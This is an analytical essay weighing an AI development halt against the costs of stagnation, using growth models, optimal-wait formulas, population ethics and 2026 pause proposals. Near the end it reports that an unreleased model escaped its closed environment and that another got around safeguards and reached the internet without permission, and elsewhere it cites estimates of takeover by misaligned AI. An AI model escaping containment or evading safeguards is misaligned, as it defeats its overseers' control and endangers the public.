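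The safest rate is above zero whenever s is above zero, which agrees with a passage from the December 2025 paper that 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers. 2PM concludes from the passage that pausing merely lengthens exposure. But according to the same passage, faster growth increases transition risk when hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The passage supports the claim that a permanent stop is dangerous, which is much weaker than the claim that every pause is dangerous.

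The case for speed also depends on everything relevant to safety speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in the 2024 version, in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time t as 1/(1 + t)². This factor might represent institutions that improve at their own pace however fast technology moves. In the example's units, the cumulative hazard is 1 if technology doesn't grow, 2 if it grows with the square root of time, and infinite if it grows in proportion to time or faster. Civilisation can survive in the first two cases, and stagnation is the safest path.

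The answer therefore depends largely on whether safety comes mainly from technology and wealth or from time. Vaccines and early detection of new diseases come from technology, while treaties and experience in handling crises depend more on time, although rich countries may find them easier to afford. Nuclear danger seems to depend more on politics than biological danger does, so a general halt to research would probably harm biosecurity more than nuclear security.

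Matt Clancy studied the biological case in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), using forecasts from the tournament described above. Faster science brings better health and higher incomes sooner, but it may also make engineered pandemics possible sooner. He found that the benefits of science clearly outweigh the harms if one leaves out the chance that such a pandemic ends advanced civilisation. With that chance included, the answer depends on whose forecasts one uses and how much one values the distant future.

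Standard economic models suggest that societies increasingly put safety before growth as they get richer, and Clancy finds this consistent with the data. That supports the Kuznets curve, but it also implies that people will become more willing to slow down a dangerous technology.

### Halting one technology

An AI halt would stop one technology while the others continued, unlike the stagnation in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Their basic result is about speeding up all technologies in proportion, and they note that encouraging vaccine research while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce danger more than changing the speed of everything. Supporters of a halt want to treat AI like the pathogen research, while opponents think it is more like the vaccines or will at least help to invent them, though it could easily be both.

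The earlier growth example allows a rough estimate of the danger from slower progress. With a halt, income reached 1.9 times its starting level after a century. Without one, it would have taken about 64 years, so the halt puts the world about 36 years behind. If the other dangers stayed constant, those 36 years would add about 3.6 percentage points of risk at Stern's hazard, 0.7 at the specialists' and 0.04 at the superforecasters'. The delay would keep growing after the first century, without limit if the halt were permanent, because the halted economy approaches a ceiling. It would also be longer if AI could speed growth up rather than only keep it steady.

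The danger that a halt is meant to prevent may be considerably larger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. These are guesses too, and a temporary halt only postpones the danger unless people find ways to make AI safer in the meantime.

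### When to stop waiting

One can compare the two dangers by asking whether waiting makes advanced AI safer to launch, and does so quickly enough to justify the extra exposure. Gan credits this comparison to Damon Binder and to Bostrom, whose model also considers the life expectancy of people alive today.

In the simplest version, humanity faces a constant background hazard b each year until it launches a superintelligence. The launch ends in catastrophe with probability r. If it goes well, it removes all other dangers. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and a launch at time t is:

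V = e^(−bt) · (1 − r)

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if people learn how to make AI safer, raises the second. If r falls by a fraction k each year, waiting pays as long as k · r/(1 − r) is greater than b. The time to launch is therefore when r has fallen to:

r\* = b/(b + k)

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falling by 10 percent a year, r\* is about 1 percent. The next table assumes that a launch today would carry a 10 percent risk:

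| Background hazard per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk worth taking | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 10 years |
| 0.02% | 10% | 0.2% | 39 years |
| 0.02% | 1% | 2% | 163 years |
| 0.001% | 10% | 0.01% | 69 years |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% | 461 years |

Waiting is worthwhile in every row, but the best wait ranges from a decade to several centuries. Slower learning can shorten or lengthen it, depending on the background hazard. At 0.1 percent, slow learning hardly justifies the exposure to that hazard, but at 0.001 percent the exposure adds so little risk that even slow learning justifies waiting for centuries.

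Waiting longer than the ideal time can still be better than launching immediately. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, launching now gives a 90 percent chance of survival, while waiting 23 years gives nearly 97 percent. The chance declines slowly after that, but it stays above 90 percent for waits of up to about 105 years. At the specialists' hazard of 0.02 percent, it stays above 90 percent for more than 500 years. On these assumptions, a halt is worse than no halt only if it lasts for generations.

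In the model, a successful launch ends all other dangers, which favors AI. If it ended only some of them, launching would be worth less and waiting would look better. However, the launch risk in the model also keeps falling, which requires people to keep learning about AI safety during a halt, perhaps with no new systems to study. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong exposure to the other dangers.

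Governments may also judge the background danger by the threat to their own survival rather than humanity's. In this model, a government that feared a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent, far more than is best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique could then do harm if it lowered the risk enough for such a government to launch but left it too high for everyone else.

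### Pauses that teach nothing

Gan's paper looks at a much shorter period, the months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. The state risk here comes from AI itself, as companies keep using the models they already have. The monthly hazard is:

λ = (h + k · Ḟ) · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast F rises. h is the state risk of using that model, and k is the risk of each further step. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both h and k.

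During a pause, Ḟ is zero, which leaves only h. If m is the knowledge gained per month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead (not the stock of ideas), and w the current monthly hazard of standing still, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard by about:

m · A − w

for each month that it lasts, provided that development later continues exactly as it would have done. If research teaches nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds danger.

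In Gan's main scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a judgement taken from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. A month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. That figure comes from fitting the model to the same forecasters' view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent, so it is not evidence that safety research works this well. On these assumptions, a month's pause at the start adds about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard and removes about 0.12. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer.

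Growing computing power can make a pause useful even if nobody learns anything. If companies keep acquiring chips while they wait, they develop AI faster afterwards and spend less time with each dangerous model. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard during the wait but removes 0.20 later, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Such a pause raises the risk if it starts in month 13 or later.

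This benefit depends on each step being equally dangerous however quickly companies take it. If faster steps are more dangerous, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit or even increase the overall risk. Many people who worry about a "compute overhang", a stock of unused chips that allows a sudden jump in capability, are worried about this rush. A halt that also limited chip production would reduce the overhang but lose the benefit of spending less time with dangerous models.

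Safety research also has to reach everyone who will later build AI. In one check of the model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a three-year pause by two rival countries left a 10.3 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3 percent. Of that 10.3 percent, 8.9 points came from the trailing country, where safety research was slower. Sharing safety research during a halt could therefore matter more than extending the halt, although with the wrong incentives, sharing could also encourage a country to launch too soon.

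## How bad lasting stagnation would be

Premise 3 could be true even if a stagnant civilisation never suffered a war or a pandemic, because the loss from never advancing might be large enough to be a catastrophe in itself. The size of the loss depends on whose welfare counts, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the biggest difference was between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live on for a billion years.

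A similar comparison works for stagnation. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive at any time in each of these futures:

- Delayed flourishing: technology stands still for a century, then progress resumes, and people flourish until Earth becomes uninhabitable a billion years from now.
- A plateau: technology never gets much better, and people live comfortably for 100,000 years until a natural disaster wipes them out.
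- Extinction: everyone dies 50 years from now.

On the impersonal view, the plateau is much closer in value to extinction than to flourishing. Humanity lasts another 100,000 years on the plateau and almost a billion with delayed flourishing, so the gap between the plateau and delayed flourishing is about 10,000 times as large as the gap between extinction and the plateau. The delay hardly matters, since it shortens the total by only a ten-millionth.

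The person-affecting view reverses this. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century, so delayed flourishing is worth hardly more to them than the plateau, while extinction in 50 years would cut many of their lives short. They could gain most from a future not on the list, in which progress continues without delay and cures ageing while they are still alive.

Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked members of the public a version of Parfit's question. Most did not find extinction uniquely bad, but many more did when the researchers told them that the future would be very good if humanity survived. Ordinary moral opinion therefore doesn't decide between the two views.

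### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes the best-known impersonal case for treating stagnation as a catastrophe. It divides existential catastrophes into four kinds, including extinction and permanent stagnation. Humanity stagnates permanently if it survives but never reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that are physically possible. This can happen if civilisation collapses and never recovers, collapses repeatedly, or levels off.

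This definition judges a society against what humanity could have achieved, so a society could be richer than today's Switzerland for as long as it lasted and still count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* draws a comparison with individual lives, in which a lifetime prison sentence counts as a terminal outcome along with death. A prisoner may live for decades, but has lost most of what he hoped to do.

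The 2025 forum essay that predicted perpetual stagnation without advanced AI described a future in which people live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes them out. It estimated that this future would have a billionth of the value that was possible. Because a billionth is so close to nothing, the essay concluded that stagnation would be about as great a loss as extinction.

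The figure of a billionth depends on how good the alternative to stagnation is. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for 100,000 years, and each lives for 80 years, about 12 trillion people will have lived. Bostrom's more modest estimate of humanity's potential is 10¹⁶ lives, from a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years. By that estimate, the plateau would achieve about a thousandth of the potential. The fraction falls to a billionth only if humanity would otherwise settle many other planets. Both fractions are tiny, but the smaller one requires much more confidence about space travel.

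The length of the plateau matters just as much. A civilisation with a 0.001 percent yearly chance of extinction, which matches the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war and engineered pathogens, would last 100,000 years on average. At Stern's 0.1 percent, it would last 1,000 years. But if people on the plateau made themselves safe enough to last a billion years, their civilisation would last about as long as a flourishing one that stayed on Earth. The two would then differ in how well people lived, and it would be hard to call the loss comparable to extinction.

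In Jones's growth model, a very long plateau is also hard to reach. With a constant population, β at 2 and initial growth of 1 percent a year, living standards would rise about 45-fold over 100,000 years if nothing else stopped growth. They would level off only if the population kept shrinking, and a population of 10 billion that shrank by 1 percent a year would be gone in about 2,300 years. A very long, comfortable plateau would therefore need another cause, such as a physical limit on technology or a government that forbids new inventions.

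### The cost of delay

On the impersonal view, permanent stagnation would be an enormous loss, but temporary stagnation would be a very small one. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the standard argument. With very advanced technology, people could settle the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents a huge number of good lives. Even Bostrom's cautious estimate of the loss was a hundred trillion potential lives per second.

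Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last for years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains as much as 10 million extra years would. Supporters of a long pause often cite this 10-million-year figure.

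By the same arithmetic, a century-long halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of existential catastrophe by just 0.00001 percentage points. Almost any temporary halt that did some good would meet that threshold.

A different test applies if the halt never ends. Bostrom (2003) counts anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential as an existential risk, so permanent stagnation falls in the same category as extinction. Suppose a halt reduced the risk from AI by eight percentage points. If permanent stagnation is nearly as great a loss as extinction, the halt is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about eight points to the chance of permanent stagnation and other existential catastrophes. The century of waiting makes no noticeable difference to this calculation.

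Bostrom's 2013 paper turns this into a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Opponents of a halt can accept this rule, but they then have to argue that the halt might become permanent or that waiting is dangerous, and can't rely on the harm of the delay itself.

The harm from a long delay in progress depends partly on what eventually ends humanity. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord considers what happens if people speed up all progress by a year, and his reasoning also applies to delays. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, a century's delay deprives people of the final century of progress, when life is presumably at its best. But if humanity ends because people invent something that kills them, delaying technology would also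 delay the end. People would still have their final century and would gain another hundred years of life at today's standard.

If Ord's second case is right, a halt has some value even if nobody learns anything during it. State risk counts against a halt, because it builds up during the wait however slowly technology advances. Both kinds of risk probably exist, so a delay might slightly raise or lower the total. On the impersonal view, that slight change would matter more than a century of lost growth.

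These conclusions depend on taking very large numbers at face value. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives implies that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Haggstrom, who largely shares Bostrom's concern about extinction, quoted this claim in a 2016 book and wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking it literally. Someone who shares his unease can still think permanent stagnation would be terrible, but has less reason to think it would be nearly as bad as everyone dying.

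### The value of larger populations

If falling birth rates caused a plateau, most of the loss on the impersonal view would come from the people who were never born. Income per person would still roughly double in Jones's example. But if a population of 10 billion shrank by 1 percent a year, the remaining years of life would add up to only about 12 billion lives of 80 years each. If it shrank half as fast, they would add up to 25 billion. Around 120 billion people have been born so far, so most of the people who will ever live would already have been born.

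Spears and Geruso argue in *After the Spike* that a shrinking population would be a loss, partly because other people invent things and share the cost of roads and hospitals. They also think a good life is worth having, so a world with more good lives is better, other things being equal. They favour a stable population over an ever-growing one.

Many philosophers reject the second claim. Jan Narveson expressed the opposing view by saying that morality is in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A child who is never conceived has nobody to complain on its behalf, and it seems odd to say that a couple who stop at two children have wronged the third. On this view, a population could shrink to nothing without any moral loss, provided that the last generations lived well. (They might not, since somebody has to look after the last old people.)

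Adding up welfare also implies that a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than one with fewer, very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, Spears and 28 other researchers argued that a moral theory can be acceptable even if it leads to this conclusion, partly because nearly every theory of population has some repugnant implication.

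Birth rates have been falling for decades, and an AI halt would not obviously lower them further. Opponents can blame a halt for the billions of missing people only if advanced AI would have prevented the population decline, perhaps by extending lives or making children easier to raise. They might also count conscious AI systems as part of the population, which would greatly increase the numbers but raise much harder moral questions.

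### Forty years or 1,400

People alive today have a separate reason to object to delay. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only their interests and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could develop medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate of about 0.07 percent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

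If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, launching gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching as long as:

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit is so high because 40 years is so short compared with 1,400. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

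A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom therefore calculates the best time to wait:

t\* = (1/k) · ln( p · (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) )

Here p is the risk of launching today, and k is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) afterwards. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, k is 0.105. A starting risk of 20 percent then justifies waiting about eight months, and one of 50 percent about nine years.

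By this formula, people who care only about their own survival should wait until the launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), which is about 19 percent in both examples. Apart from the small m₁, this has the same form as the earlier rule for humanity's survival, b/(b + k), where b is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that destroys humanity. The threshold for humanity is much lower, about 1 percent when b is 0.1 percent, because such a catastrophe is far less likely than ordinary death.

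The best wait also depends on how fast AI becomes safer:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader found the mistake by recalculating it.)

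Other assumptions change the waits, but most remain fairly short. If people value each year 3 percent less than the year before, the eight months become 2.6 years and the nine years become about 11. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they have less time to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he advises developers to build AGI (AI with general abilities at human level or above) quickly and then pause before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause comes at the end and lasts about nine months. If developers could reach AGI at once, he would have them do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

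In this model, halting AI for 50 years is much worse for people alive today than launching it immediately with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Their life expectancy would be about 430 years with the halt, even if AI were perfectly safe afterwards, and 1,120 years with the immediate launch.

### How fast people die

The constant death rate in the formula makes waiting look worse than it is. If the rate never changes, an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of that. Most people alive today are fairly young, so they can wait some years with little chance of dying.

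Using the actual rate in the formula makes the best wait before launch much longer. If AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years when the risk starts at 20 percent, and from nine years to about 20 when it starts at 50 percent. These longer waits are somewhat overestimated, because more of today's population will die each year as it ages. Even so, a pause of roughly a decade can be in the interests of people alive now in cases where the published table gives a best wait of no more than a year.

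Medical progress without superintelligence would also lengthen the wait. Bostrom acknowledges this, giving the example of a treatment that would soon cut age-related decline by 90 percent. People might then prefer to launch AI in 50 years, when it would be much safer. DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, even though it could change the answer considerably.

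The objection is strong. If medicine raised average remaining life to 200 years without superintelligence, the waits under the formula would be about 16 and 24 years, instead of eight months and nine years. Nobody knows how to extend lives that much, but Bostrom doesn't know how to build safe superintelligence either, and he still models several rates of progress in safety research. In his reply he agreed that better longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would justify a later launch, but noted that progress in longevity had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

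### Whose preferences count

Bostrom measures what is good for people mainly by the length and quality of their lives. Haggstrom objects that this ignores what most people want. He thinks the average person would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, but it seems a better guess than that people would accept a 97 percent risk.

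People also care about what happens after their deaths. One reader of Bostrom's paper supposed that everyone alive was willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. When the risk started at 20 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk of launching would be about 6 percent, and people would still expect to live for about a thousand years. A small concern for future generations therefore removes much of the case for launching quickly.

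Haggstrom objects that informed consent is missing. He accepts that asking for everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anybody takes such a risk. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion of his paper by saying that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't show that a company or a government is entitled to act on the result.

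Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people at once would then be acceptable if the survivors' remaining life expectancy rose from 40 years to 1,400. The reader thought nearly everybody would find that trade horrifying, yet it is better for humanity than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that people may reasonably judge a deadly lottery differently from allowing technology to advance. He also wrote that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics.

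His case for speed gives little support to the stagnation argument anyway. The people who would live on a plateau in the 22nd century and later do not exist yet, and a policy as large as an AI halt would change who meets whom and which children they have. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive under the halt would also have been born without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On a strict person-affecting view, a plateau in 2200 would be worse for nobody, because the people living on it would never have been born without the halt.

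### What extra consumption is worth

Economists usually measure a loss of growth by how much the missing consumption would have improved people's lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones weighs this against the risk of extinction. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use AI before switching it off for good, after which consumption stagnates permanently.

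The planner should keep using AI as long as:

g/δ > v

In this rule, g is the growth rate that AI provides, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. Since g/δ is 10, which is higher than v, the planner switches AI on. As people get richer, v rises because an extra year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and the planner stops when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, g/δ would be 5, which is below today's v, and the planner would never start.

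How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, the exponent for how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set at 1.5. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. Jones's rule gives:

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction on the way | Highest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
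|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% | 8% |

A planner with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three risk to humanity's survival, while one with γ = 2 would stop using AI after less than five years. Economists often use values between 1 and 3, so even those who agree on all the facts about AI could reach opposite conclusions about using it.

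The same scale shows how bad a plateau would be for the people living on it. Suppose that consumption levels off at 1.9 times today's American level, and that being dead counts as zero. People on the plateau would then have about 92 percent of the welfare that unlimited consumption could give them if γ is 2, and about 82 percent if γ is 1.5. Losing about 8 to 18 percent of welfare forever would be serious, but each person's life would still be good. To support the claim that permanent stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction, one must also count the additional people or additional years that advanced technology might have made possible.

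AI might also save lives, and Jones finds that this makes far larger risks acceptable. Extra years of life lose value much more slowly than extra purchases do, if they lose value at all. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life, a planner who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 percent risk, even if nobody got any richer. The strongest welfare argument against a halt is therefore about medicine, as it is for Bostrom.

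Jones's example makes the halt look worse than it probably would be, since it allows no growth from sources other than AI. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to include such growth, as well as safety research during a pause. Both additions give the planner a reason to accept less risk.

### The steady state

Some economists have thought that an end to growth would not be a disaster. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that a "stationary state" of capital and population would, on the whole, be a considerable improvement. He disliked a society in which people spent their lives trampling and elbowing each other to get ahead, and he thought rich countries needed fairer distribution more than greater production.

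In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), the ecological economist Herman Daly argued for keeping the population and the stock of goods constant, at a level that nature could sustain. He thought growth can become "uneconomic", meaning that the damage from producing more exceeds the benefit. If he is right, some of the consumption lost to stagnation would not have been worth having.

Neither Mill nor Daly was defending technological stagnation. Mill expected inventions to continue and wanted people to use them to work less. Daly distinguished growth, which uses more material, from development, which makes better use of the same material, and he wanted development to continue. A world where TFP rose by 1 percent a year and everyone took the gain as leisure would suit them both. Their work is good evidence that people can live well without ever-rising consumption, but much weaker evidence that they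 can live well without new knowledge.

The usual objection to ending growth is that it would leave many people in poverty. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and a plateau that is comfortable for others would not help them if their incomes stayed that low. If γ is 1, someone who consumes a twentieth of what the average American does has half as much welfare per year.

Mill made an exception for poor countries, where he thought more production was still important. These countries can grow for a long time by adopting technology that exists elsewhere. Average income in the world is less than a third of the American average, so raising everyone to the American level would more than triple the world average without any new inventions. South Korea went from poverty to wealth in about two generations, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used. Poor countries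 could still escape poverty if technology stagnated at the frontier, but it would be harder without further advances such as cheaper solar panels and better seeds.

Disease is a harder problem for defenders of a steady state. Existing medicine could prevent most of the nearly five million deaths of young children each year, but it can't cure Alzheimer's disease or most advanced cancers, however fairly governments distribute it. Under stagnation, medicine could even become less effective. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria already kill more than a million people a year, and resistance keeps spreading, so doctors need new drugs just to keep treating the infections they can treat today.

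During an AI halt, medical researchers could still look for those drugs with help from existing models. The halt would harm patients by delaying treatments that advanced AI would have helped find sooner. The delay could range from a few years for some treatments to generations for a cure for ageing.

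## How long an AI halt would last

Most of the harms of a halt, including the delay for patients, depend on how long it lasts. A plateau takes generations to develop, so premise 4 holds only if the halt lasts for generations. Most people who call for a slowdown want something much shorter.

### Proposals and their end conditions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for the shortest delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers use the time for safety research. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He wants companies to slow down but keep training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause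 "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence by about ten years. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes how the US and Chinese governments could push it back from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause, but according to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly, and each side would verify that the other was complying.

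In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter ten-year pause. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones.

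The other two proposals set no end date. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes an end conditional on scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration. According to Bostrom, it would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect the treaty to end eventually, perhaps after people have enhanced human intelligence.

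An AI treaty of "unlimited duration" could still end if a country withdrew, because the phrase means only that the treaty has no expiry date. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences for an unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew thirty years later.

Only the last two proposals could halt AI development for a century if they worked as intended. For the others, premise 4 is true only if the halt lasts much longer than planned.

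### Pauses in late 2026

By early December 2026, no government had ordered a halt. Some companies had delayed their own work, which shows how long developers are willing to wait voluntarily, though these delays don't count as an AI halt.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

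Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. But Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

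Governments have been less willing to slow down than companies. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

These pauses suggest that companies under pressure stop for weeks or months, not decades. They are weaker evidence about how long a halt under a treaty would last, because a treaty would remove much of that pressure by stopping competitors too.

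### How a halt could become permanent

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could "calcify" into a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

Stigma is one reason a halt might last too long. If the halt came from a mass movement against AI, superintelligence could become so disreputable that no politician would want to reopen the question, even after researchers had solved the problem that prompted the halt. Bostrom thinks a halt designed by officials for practical reasons would be less likely to last too long.

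Bureaucracy could also prolong a halt. People may blame an agency for approving a system that causes a disaster, but they will rarely blame it for a cure that was never discovered, so its staff have reason to keep asking for more tests. Companies that have adapted to the halt may also come to prefer it, since it protects them from new competitors.

People could also keep postponing the end of a halt even if they all wanted it to end eventually. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but never wants to do it right now. Suppose that resuming AI development immediately causes 10 units of harm, from public fear and disruption, while each year of delay loses benefits worth 6. Resuming now is better than waiting a year, because the 10 units of harm happen either way. But if officials give everything after this year half as much weight, next year's 10 counts as 5 and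 the lost 6 counts as 3. Waiting then seems to do 8 units of harm instead of 10, so they wait. If they make the same choice every year for ten years, they lose benefits worth 60 to postpone a harm of 10.

Officials can have reason to postpone AI even if they aren't short-sighted. They are rarely very old or very ill, so they can wait for safer AI with little risk of dying first, and by the time they can't, younger people have replaced them. In Bostrom's formula, though, the resulting wait is long but finite. If the people in charge have a yearly death rate of 0.3 percent, and AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they should wait about 21 years and launch at a risk of about 2 percent. They would postpone AI forever only if they were also biased towards the present or kept demanding lower risks.

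In most technologies, competition prevents endless delay because a company that keeps waiting loses to one that goes ahead. Bostrom thinks this would probably hold for AI too, unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is therefore the most dangerous case, since nobody could continue the work and show that it could be done safely.

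Such a ban might also need a powerful enforcement agency, and Bostrom warns that the future could shift in a "more totalitarian direction". A government able to find every secret AI project could probably also find its political opponents, including those who wanted to lift the ban. This would be terrible in itself, and it would make stagnation harder to escape.

How likely the inspectors enforcing a halt are to become a world government depends on what they have to watch. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material in most of the world's countries for over fifty years without becoming one. Frontier AI currently depends on a fairly small number of very large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Monitoring them would be more like inspecting nuclear reactors than reading everyone's messages.

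### What would end a halt early

Such inspections would become less effective as training got cheaper. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in a little over six years, even if chips got no better. If a halt slowed progress so much that costs only halved every two years, the same fall would take 20 years. Far more people could then break the ban, and enforcers would have to choose between tolerating violations and monitoring much smaller computers. A long halt might therefore collapse or become oppressive. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of this problem by restricting research on algorithms, but that research is much harder to police than a data centre because it can be done on a whiteboard.

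Competition between countries could end a halt much sooner. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A country that halts alone therefore has about a year before it has to restart or accept second place. Bostrom considers a halt by the leading developer relatively attractive because it expires when a competitor catches up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei accepts a slowdown only if China does not overtake the United States and its allies.

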